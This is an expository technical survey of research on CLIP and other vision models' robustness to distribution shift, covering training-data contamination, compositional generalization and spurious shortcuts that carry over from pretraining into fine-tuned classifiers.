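Selecting training data can help more than adding to it. The creators of LAION took image-text pairs from a general web crawl and used OpenAI's CLIP to discard those whose image and text were too dissimilar. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, filtering with a sufficiently robust classifier moves the slope toward that classifier's slope, but not past it. They did not check whether CLIP met the theorem's condition for LAION. Tu and colleagues later found that curated training data improved the accuracy of CLIP's Vision Transformers and their detection of unfamiliar classes, but did not make their confidence match their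 accuracy more closely.

### What matters after fine-tuning

Much of the difference between pretraining sources can disappear when the whole network trains on a new task. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained standard image networks on many versions of ImageNet and on other datasets, then fine-tuned them on iWildCam. They compared each group's line with the lines for networks trained from scratch and networks pretrained on all of ImageNet.

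| Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images instead of 1.28 million | Lower, but well above training from scratch |
| 5,000 images | About the same as training from scratch |
| 232 broad classes instead of 1,000 | Slightly lower |
| 5 broad classes | Lower, but still above training from scratch |
| Only objects instead of only animals | About the same |
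| More classes with fewer images in each | About the same |
| More subtypes within each class | About the same |
| Species photographs instead of ImageNet | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractals | Much lower, but above training from scratch |

The comparison of objects and animals is surprising because iWildCam tests animal recognition. Only about 1% of a sample of ImageNet images contained both an object class and an animal class, so stray animals in the object photographs are unlikely to explain the result. Realistic generated images worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images, but did slightly worse at a million.

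The number of images mattered most in this experiment, unlike in the earlier ones, where each model learned from a single source. Here the models were pretrained and then fine-tuned on about 130,000 images, and the effect of a very small pretraining set probably doesn't last through that much fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning on iWildCam, CLIP models pretrained on data from OpenAI, YFCC or LAION also fell on the same line as ImageNet-pretrained models. Ramanujan and colleagues call the CLIP results preliminary. Their findings may be specific to iWildCam, since pretraining does not change the line on FMOW, a dataset of satellite images.

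### Robustness to rare classes

Language and the training task matter more for robustness to class imbalance. In web data, a few classes are very common and most are rare. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that a class's frequency correlated less strongly with accuracy on that class for CLIP than for supervised classifiers.

CLIP is robust to class imbalance partly because it compares each image only with the captions in its batch. A batch of 1,024 examples from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class is not compared with every common class at each step. When Wen and colleagues gave a supervised classifier a random subset of the classes at each step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. More descriptive captions, more varied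 images within each class and more data also helped.

These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, who measured accuracy under distribution shift. They don't show that CLIP handles rare *groups* well, such as gulls photographed on land. Leaving some classes out of a batch keeps "gull" from dominating rarer birds, but it doesn't increase the share of gulls photographed on land.

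### Does the baseline favor CLIP?

All these measurements of CLIP's effective robustness use ImageNet accuracy as the reference, and CLIP did not train on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of reference can determine which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. Models had lower accuracy on a reference from the other group's training source, which lowered the ImageNet-V2 accuracy predicted for them and made them look more robust by comparison.

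Their remedy predicts shifted accuracy from both references:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b,$$

where $x$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ is accuracy on a test set from the other source. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted sets, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Models | ImageNet reference only | Both references |
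|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Models trained on LAION lose their 11-point lead over models trained on ImageNet. The baseline was partly fitted to these same models, which pulls their effective robustness toward zero, so models left out of the fit are a better test. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

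How much this undermines CLIP's reputation for robustness depends on what accuracy on the second reference set measures. If LAION contains many drawings, accuracy on a LAION test set partly reflects skill at recognizing drawings, so controlling for that accuracy removes some of the robustness benefit. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are much more similar to each other than either is to the shifted sets. They acknowledge that sets such as ImageNet-Sketch may not be truly out-of-distribution for models trained on web data. The method also requires knowing the training data, so it cannot answer this question for OpenAI's original CLIP.

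The two-reference result is compatible with Fang and colleagues' main finding. At equal ImageNet accuracy, a model trained on LAION usually does better on sketches than one trained on ImageNet, and the training data explain the difference. Shi and colleagues dispute only whether that difference reflects a general robustness to distribution shift.

### Broken correlations or broader coverage

The source of the images may matter because it affects how well the background predicts the label. A web collection shows ducks in ponds but also in kitchens, cartoons and company logos, so water predicts "duck" less reliably and training should favor the bird's shape more. In terms of description length, the water shortcut leaves more errors to correct, while shape stays equally accurate.

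None of these experiments tests that explanation directly. Broader coverage in the training data would produce much the same results, because a network trained on drawings of ducks should recognize more drawings of ducks, whether or not it relies on water to recognize ducks in photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that changing which images CLIP trained on strongly affected its effective robustness on artistic styles but barely affected it on photographs, a pattern that fits the coverage explanation well.

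The evidence on backgrounds is mixed. Zero-shot CLIP does unusually well on ObjectNet, where objects appear against random backgrounds, but ObjectNet also varies the objects' rotation and the viewpoint. Tu and colleagues compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other models on ImageNet photographs labeled by visual factor. Relative to its overall accuracy, CLIP did better than the other models on six of ten factors, including shape, texture and color, and worse on pose and partly visible objects. On background, it followed the same trend as the others.

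Researchers could test whether weaker correlations between objects and backgrounds make CLIP more robust by training it on datasets with the same styles, classes and number of images, varying only how often each object appears with its usual background. If weaker correlations are the cause, worst-group accuracy should rise as that pairing becomes less reliable, even though CLIP has seen no new kinds of images.

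## Whether CLIP generalizes or has seen similar images

Test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet, which contains very few drawings. But the web is full of drawings, paintings and logos, so these sets may be in-distribution for CLIP. If so, the robustness that Fang and colleagues traced to CLIP's training images may only reflect the presence of the tested styles in those images. Alternatively, CLIP may have learned from varied images to represent objects separately from style, which should also help it with styles it has never seen.

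### Removing the closest matches

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their vectors in a trained CLIP image network. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with a sketch's similarity to its closest match in LAION, from 35% at a similarity of 0.38 to as much as 69% for duplicated sketches.

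That correlation could arise because common objects are easier to recognize and also have more close matches. Removing the matches and retraining is a better test. For each test image $t$, Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted every LAION image $x$ that was closer to it than anything in ImageNet:

$$s(t,x)\;>\;\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x').$$

They started with about 200 million LAION images, having already removed near duplicates within LAION, and added the ImageNet training set. After the deletions, each test image was as far from the combined training data as from the ImageNet training set alone. They then trained a new CLIP model on each version of the data.

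| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

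For each of the other four test sets, fewer than 400,000 images were close enough to delete, and accuracy on that set changed by less than half a point.

A model trained only on ImageNet that scores 68.3% there would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored 44.8% without the close matches in its training data, so removing them reduced its 36-point advantage by only about 5 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches are one cause of CLIP's performance but not the main one. They also point out that their test was limited because, for a test sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left sketches of other animals and objects.

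### Removing every drawing

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up by the same researchers and two others, closed that gap. It distinguishes *sample contamination*, where the training data contain near copies of test images, from *domain contamination*, where the training data contain other images in the same style.

The researchers labeled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or *renditions*, a category that covers drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. They used these labels to train classifiers that sorted all 200 million images. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a category belonged there. By this strict count, at least 7.9% of LAION images are renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The training set from the earlier experiment, which excluded close matches to any of the six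 test sets, was still at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million images.

Sorting produced one collection of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. The table compares CLIP models that were each trained on 57 million images. The researchers removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
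| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on them by more than half. The relative loss was about the same at every training size from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy, which shows that the loss did not come from removing the ambiguous images that the strict filter also discarded. The filter was only 95% precise on a separate set of labeled images, so some renditions probably remained in the natural collection, and a perfect filter might have produced a larger loss.

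Photographs still taught CLIP something about drawings. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

The two papers' measurements do not conflict, although the follow-up presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier paper. Deleting the drawings most similar to the test images hurt CLIP's performance only a little, but deleting nearly all drawings hurt it a lot. CLIP may therefore need drawings in its training data, but not ones that closely resemble the test images. Neither experiment controlled which objects appeared in which styles, so neither could show whether CLIP had learned to recognize a drawn dog from photographs of dogs and drawings of other things.

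### Learning a style from other objects

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which styles and objects appeared in the training data. They trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs and selected images from DomainNet, which has the same classes in several styles. In the sketch experiment, the test images were always sketches of the same held-out classes, but the model had to choose among all of DomainNet's classes.

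| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of held-out classes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of classes offered as wrong answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes not offered as answers | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes offered as wrong answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes not offered as answers | 36.9% |
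| Four other styles, and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles, such as paintings and clip art, raised accuracy by more than 10 points even when the model had never trained on DomainNet's sketches. This is evidence that the model can generalize to a new style. The best accuracy without training on sketches of the held-out classes was 36.9%, which closes about 70% of the gap between the model trained only on photographs and the model that had trained on such sketches.

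Adding sketches of some classes to the training data did not help the model classify sketches of other classes when all of these classes were possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to use sketch style as a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of a limited set of classes, the style itself predicts those classes, and the model misclassifies sketches of anything else. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points. Those sketches came from a different dataset, so avoiding the shortcut may not explain the whole gain.

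These results could reconcile the two LAION experiments. After Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the close matches, CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from other objects and what the tested objects look like from photographs. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation but say further work must rule out other factors. Their training sets had only about 0.5 to 10 million images.

### What the networks share when they succeed

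DomainNet's quick doodles were an exception. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognized 50.7% of new doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes, even though its training data included those other classes in all the other styles.

The captions seemed a possible cause because half of them named the style, which could have encouraged the model to represent doodles separately from other pictures. When Kempf and colleagues used only captions that left out the style, the final representations of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%.

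The difference was in the earlier layers. For each class in each style, the researchers identified a *circuit*, made up of the neurons that most affected the model's answer and the strongest connections between them. Doodle circuits shared fewer neurons with the circuits for other styles, and their graph-similarity score was 0.218, compared with 0.268 among the other styles. A network that processes doodles separately can still recognize doodles of the classes it saw drawn that way in training, but it cannot apply what it learned about other classes from photographs and paintings.

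The final representations also overlapped more where generalization succeeded. Training on several styles instead of only photographs increased the share of important features that clip art had in common with other styles by about 7 percentage points. The increase for sketches was about 4 points. This evidence is correlational, and only one style failed so clearly. The study did not test whether forcing a network to share its circuits improves generalization.

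### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to avoid contamination is to create images the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that the blur, noise and compression in an older robustness test are common in LAION. They designed six new distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with unrelated image patches.

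One large model, pretrained on 2 billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly into 16 broad classes. Its accuracy averaged 57% over the six distortions, compared with about 6% for guessing, and rose to 88% after further training on images with the same distortions. The model therefore generalized substantially to distortions it had probably never seen, but training on them helped a great deal. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the distortions. LAION-C changes photographs instead of replacing them with drawings, so these results don't contradict the large loss on renditions.

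Failures on unusual images persist in newer models. *OODBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on 40,000 pairs of objects and categories and reports a notable drop in accuracy even when the categories are common.

The same problem arises outside vision. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, transferred between kinds of sound better than other models did, but only in comparisons that used a collection of environmental sounds from a source also used in its pretraining data. On transfer between music collections, it scored 0.620 and a rival model scored 0.619. The study had only one environmental collection, so it could not separate generalization from familiarity. Newer test data may not solve this problem. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports that pretrained forecasting models still benefited from familiarity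 with a type of data even when all the test data was newer than the models.

### What each explanation predicts for a new task

CLIP could reach the same zero-shot accuracy by generalizing or by having seen similar images, but the results for a downstream learner could differ. The table shows two ways a representation with three coordinates might encode drawings.

| | Photograph | Drawing, shared bird direction | Drawing, separate bird direction |
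|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | $(1,0,0)$ | $(1,3,0)$ | $(0,3,1)$ |
| Landbird | $(-1,0,0)$ | $(-1,3,0)$ | $(0,3,-1)$ |

A zero-shot classifier can classify all the images correctly with the weights $(1,0,0)$ if the direction is shared, or $(1,0,1)$ if the directions are separate. CLIP could learn either set of weights from captions if its pretraining data included both photographs and drawings of birds.

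A linear probe trained only on photographs has the maximum-margin solution $(1,0,0)$ in both cases. With a shared direction, the probe also classifies the drawings correctly, so the bird is a simple feature in every style once a probe has learned it in one. With separate directions, the probe gives both drawings a score of zero, even though the representation distinguishes them perfectly. It then needs labeled examples in each style, and pretraining doesn't help with a style it didn't cover.

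CLIP seems to be closer to the first case, at least for styles in its training data. The probe that Radford and colleagues fitted to ImageNet lost only 4.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy would have collapsed if the directions were entirely separate.

In the general form of the first case, the representation is a sum of an object part and a style part,

$$\phi = u_{\text{object}}+v_{\text{style}}.$$

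Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, prove that if a representation has this form and the parts are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier needs training on only two combinations per object and per style. With ten objects and ten styles, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80.

Their experiments also suggest how such a representation arises. They trained networks from scratch on artificial images with two varying properties, such as shape and color. Quadrupling the number of images without adding new combinations left accuracy 60 to 80% lower on unseen combinations. When training included a moderate variety of combinations, a probe trained on every combination could decode both properties perfectly, but the networks classified only 60 to 80% of unseen combinations correctly. The sum became a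 good description only when training covered more than about three quarters of the combinations. Broad coverage and generalization can therefore go together, because enough coverage can produce a representation that generalizes.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) found that a sum of this kind explains between 40% and 60% of the relevant variation in CLIP and other pretrained networks, which is above the random baseline but far from complete. Probes did better on unseen combinations in networks that fit the sum better.

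*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tests CLIP on more realistic tasks by fine-tuning it on images in several styles or settings and evaluating it on another. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in LAION predicted accuracy only weakly, and how closely CLIP had matched the image to its correct label before fine-tuning predicted it much better. This counts against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which a similar training image is enough. But a good match before fine-tuning could come from either coverage or generalization.

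Teterwak and colleagues then divided the test images by the strength of this match. The best single method averaged 84.7% on well-matched images and 57.1% on poorly matched ones. Poorly matched images are also harder in general, so a fairer comparison is with a model that also trained on the test style. The best method trailed that model by 6.3 points on well-matched images and 18.7 points on poorly matched ones. Much of this shortfall comes from one dataset of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras. Without it, the gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points, so fine-tuning still generalized less well where pretraining had not already connected the image to its label.

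## Shortcuts that pretraining introduces or leaves in place

Pretraining can give a downstream learner shortcuts as well as useful features. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that a shortcut from the pretraining data can survive in a downstream model even when it is absent from the downstream data.

### A yellow square on the dogs

In Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion, training cannot change good features in directions perpendicular to all the downstream inputs. A shortcut can survive for the same reason, as a linear classifier with two input coordinates shows.

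Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the second is 1 if the picture contains a yellow square. Pretraining has put a weight of 2 on the square. If no downstream training picture contains a square, that weight stays at 2. A cat with a square scores $2-w_1$, where $w_1$ is the weight on the animal, so the classifier labels it a dog unless training has raised $w_1$ above 2.

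Salman and colleagues tested this by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, where dogs make up 118 of the 1,000 classes. They pretrained ResNet-18s on this version and on the clean one, then adapted both to 11 other datasets, including cars, flowers and food. None of the downstream training data contained the square. With $C$ for the classifier and $T$ for the operation that adds the square, they measured how often the square turned a right answer into a wrong one:

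$$P\big(C(T(x))\ne y \;\big|\; C(x)=y\big).$$

A square can also cause mistakes by covering part of an object, so the evidence for transfer is the difference between the two networks.

| | Only the last layer retrained | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream data without the square | Shortcut survives on all 11 datasets | Survives, but more weakly |
| Square added at random to all downstream classes | Shortcut partly survives | Shortcut removed |
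| Other architectures, adapted to CIFAR-10 | Shortcut survives | More resistant than ResNet-18 |

Marking a small share of the dogs was enough. Marking more made the ImageNet classifier more sensitive to the square but had no clear effect on the downstream classifiers.

Balanced data did not fully remove the shortcut from frozen networks, although Deep Feature Reweighting relies on balanced data to do this. The difference could arise because the representation entangles the square with features the task needs.

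### Shortcuts from ordinary pretraining data

ImageNet also contains shortcuts that nobody planted. An ImageNet classifier tends to predict "tennis ball" when a picture contains a yellow circle, and "chain-link fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. Salman and colleagues overlaid these patterns on test images from CIFAR-10, which has neither class. Networks pretrained on ImageNet then predicted particular CIFAR-10 classes more often than others, whether the researchers had retrained only the last layer or all the weights. Networks trained from scratch spread their predictions almost evenly across the classes. These results show that the response to the patterns survives fine-tuning, but they don't show how many errors it causes on ordinary photographs.

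In a test with faces, a network was pretrained to tell old people from young ones using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. It was then fine-tuned on 2,500 faces from each of the four groups. Even though fine-tuning could change all the weights, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced faces. Full fine-tuning on balanced data therefore does not always erase a pretrained shortcut, although it did erase the yellow-square one.

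Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied how much downstream data it takes to overwrite a pretrained bias. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to recognize gender and three others to recognize hats, bangs or chubbiness, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA images to detect 11 other attributes. Pretraining on gender increased gender bias for only four of these attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Bias carried over more when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the downstream data and when it was harder to learn than gender. The effect weakened with more fine-tuning data, disappearing at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

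Small changes to the downstream data also helped. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a network pretrained with the self-supervised method MoCo wrongly reported eye bags in men much more often than in women.

| Women's share of training images with eye bags | False-positive rate for women minus rate for men | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | −0.46 | 0.88 |
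| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 |

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Most of the bias disappeared, and the network still detected eye bags almost as well as before.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman's team found more persistent bias because Salman's team froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow square result but not the face test, where bias persisted after full fine-tuning. For language models, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) likewise found that reducing a model's social biases before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards on two classification tasks. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the differences between groups better than biases in the pretrained model did.

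### Yellow birds and human faces

These experiments started with a suspected shortcut. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, instead searched for features that one training method uses and another does not. For each test image $x$, they trained many networks on random subsets $S'$ of the training data and fitted a linear approximation to the network's output,

$$f(x,S')\approx\theta_x\cdot \mathbf 1_{S'},$$

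where $\mathbf 1_{S'}$ lists which training images are in the subset. Each entry of $\theta_x$ estimates how much one training image affects the answer for $x$.

They computed these vectors for both training methods and removed from each vector the part it shared with its counterpart from the other method. They used the main directions of variation in what remained to find groups of test images that the two methods handled differently. A person then guessed which feature the images in each group shared and tested the guess by adding that feature to other images.

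One paper compared ResNet-50s trained from scratch with ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, using Waterbirds. One group of images contained yellow landbirds, and another contained landbirds with human faces in the background. Adding a yellow square 40 pixels wide raised the average probability of "landbird" by 12 points in the networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 4 points in the pretrained ones. Adding a face lowered the probability by 1 point in the networks trained from scratch and raised it by up to 4 points in the pretrained ones. The paper also reports smaller average effects. For yellow, these were +9 points in the networks trained from scratch and −2 in the pretrained ones, and for faces they were 0 and +3.

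Pretraining removed the color shortcut but introduced one based on faces. A likely reason is that faces are harder to learn than color from a small dataset. ImageNet pretraining can supply features that respond to people, and fine-tuning can use them if people appear more often behind landbirds. The face effect is small, however, and the pretrained networks were much more accurate overall, at 89.1% compared with 63.9% without pretraining.

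### Which failures pretraining can repair

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose that pretraining helps with extrapolation to new inputs but does not correct biases in the downstream data. They distinguish *out-of-support* shifts, where the test data contain inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, from *in-support* shifts, where only the frequencies of inputs change. A classifier trained on daytime photographs and tested on nighttime ones faces an out-of-support shift. If most cats are indoors in the training data and outdoors in the test data, but both settings occur in training, the shift is in-support.

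The argument again starts with a linear classifier. Suppose the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ with fewer dimensions than the input space, and the logistic loss has a minimum, which rules out linearly separable data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ converges to

$$\hat w=w^*+\operatorname{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every training input. Pretraining can therefore change the classifier's answers only for inputs that lie partly outside $W$. The yellow square also persisted outside $W$, so under the theorem, pretraining can make those answers better or worse.

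They tested the rule on four altered versions of ImageNet. They fine-tuned two pretrained Vision Transformers, one of them CLIP, and measured effective robustness relative to a network trained from scratch.

| Training images | Test images | Type of shift | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
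| 500 classes common, 500 rare | Frequencies reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
| No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The baseline is narrow because it comes from a single network measured at different points in training. Lower learning rates preserved some of CLIP's zero-shot robustness to the misleading tint but generally reduced accuracy on both the training and test distributions.

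Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on existing test sets when they compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

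A classifier divided the shifted images into those that could pass for ImageNet images and those that could not. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped more with the unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-V2, it helped little with either group, possibly because the images are harder rather than unfamiliar.

### Rare exceptions and the last-layer evidence

Waterbirds seems to be an exception to the rule. Its training set includes birds on the wrong background, so the shift is in-support. Yet in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, pretraining greatly raised worst-group accuracy under standard training. The gain was small on the much larger CelebA.

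The number of exceptions to the shortcut in the training data may explain the difference. Waterbirds has too few waterbirds on land for a network trained from scratch to learn what they have in common, but a pretrained network can generalize better from each one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for an unusual result of their own. Pretraining did improve effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the misleading tint, perhaps because images with other tints were almost new to the network. Part of the Waterbirds gain also comes from recognizing birds better overall, which a measure of effective robustness would subtract.

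If the shortcut never fails in training, conflicting examples are out-of-support, so the rule allows pretraining to determine which feature the model uses. This fits the ambiguous fine-tuning tests, where language models with enough pretraining sometimes followed the grammatical rule even though fine-tuning included no conflicting sentences.

The last-layer experiments support the other half of the rule, that pretraining does not correct bias in the downstream data. Linear classifiers trained on features from frozen ImageNet networks did far worse on the worst group when fitted to the biased Waterbirds training set than when fitted to balanced data. The classifiers could use the bird's shape in both cases, but with biased data, also using the background lowered the training loss.

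Pretraining and last-layer retraining (DFR) should therefore correct different errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMOW, where a model must handle satellite images from later years and perform well in every region. Pretraining and DFR each improved effective robustness, and combining them improved it most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors in each set.

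### Fine-tuning on 64 faces

If pretraining can handle extrapolation, a small, unbiased downstream dataset may be enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built one for classifying hair color from 32 CelebA photographs of women. They used an image-editing model to change blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond, and kept only the changes inside the hair region. Each original and its edited copy have opposite labels but the same face, so age, gender and hairstyle cannot predict the label.

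A CLIP model had very little effective robustness when fine-tuned on all of CelebA, but high accuracy and high effective robustness when fine-tuned on these 64 images. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more images. Editing images worked better than selecting equal numbers of photographs from each group.

Unlike DFR, this method does not require a list of shortcuts in advance, but it needs a way to change the core feature and nothing else. CLIP also had an advantage because fine-tuning began from its zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond".

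A dataset of women provides little evidence about how the classifier should treat men, so the classifier mostly inherits that behavior from CLIP's pretraining. The inherited behavior was good enough for hair color, but when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned their gender-biased age classifier on 5,000 young women and 5,000 old women, it still associated men with old age.

### Shortcuts inside CLIP

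Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for CLIP's own misleading features. They trained a sparse autoencoder to describe each image with 64 active components out of 30,000, then estimated how much each component contributed to the match $y$ between an image and a class name. For a component with activation $a_j$, the estimate is

$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

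which approximates the drop in $y$ if the component were set to zero.

For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each component usually contributed on images of that class. They then examined images from other classes that matched the class name unusually well, and flagged components whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above the usual level. After checking these by hand, they counted 232 failures in a CLIP ViT-B/16. The last column shows how much longer class descriptions and phrases such as "an image of a" improved the AUROC for separating real class members from the misleading images.

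| Cause | Cases | Example | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | "Crane", the bird or the machine | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | "Egyptian cat" | +0.055 |
| Text visible in the image | 21 | A printed word that resembles the class name | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | An object that often accompanies the class | −0.005 |

Better prompt wording helps when the class name is ambiguous, but it does not reduce reliance on spurious correlations, which suggests that this reliance comes from what CLIP learned about images and their captions.

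Dreyer and colleagues compared the text-based classifier with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image representations. The text-based classifier was more robust to spurious correlations but much worse with ambiguous names and visible text, although larger CLIP models did better. A linear classifier learns from labeled images, so ambiguous names don't affect it, but it can pick up shortcuts from those images.

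The choice of test cases probably exaggerates both differences. The researchers found the naming problems by looking for errors in the text-based classifier, and the spurious correlations they tested included 50 that earlier work had found in ImageNet. It is unclear whether the count of 57 includes any of those 50.

A linear classifier can turn a feature of the representation into a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues trained one to detect melanoma from the representation of a CLIP model for skin lesions, and found that it treated a red tint as evidence against cancer. Making the images redder reduced accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

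They then retrained the classifier while randomly shifting each representation along the direction associated with redness. Extra red now reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. They found the direction by comparing images that activated the red component strongly with images that activated it weakly, so they did not need color labels.

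## Whether larger vision models rely less on spurious features

Developers can scale up a vision model by adding parameters (the weights that training adjusts) or pretraining data, and they can improve the data by selecting images and captions more carefully. The strongest models usually combine all three, so comparing a new large model with an old small one can't show which change reduced the reliance on shortcuts.

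Higher overall accuracy can also be mistaken for lower reliance on spurious features. Izmailov and colleagues found that a network's in-distribution accuracy usually predicted its worst-group accuracy after they refitted the last layer. A model that is better at recognizing birds will classify more photos of waterbirds on land correctly, even if the background influences it as much as before.

### Early evidence from fine-tuned classifiers

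Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned networks of several sizes on Waterbirds with standard training. Each network came in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet-1k and the other on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
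| Vision Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Vision Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Vision Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50, three times as wide | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

Adding parameters helped steadily only with the larger pretraining set. With the smaller set, the largest network of each type did worse than the mid-sized network, although the average accuracy of the Vision Transformers kept rising with size.

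Ghosal and colleagues attribute the gains to better generalization from the few training images that contradict the shortcut. When they removed 90% of the waterbirds on land, the ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst group fell to near chance. The small Vision Transformer's accuracy also fell, but by less.

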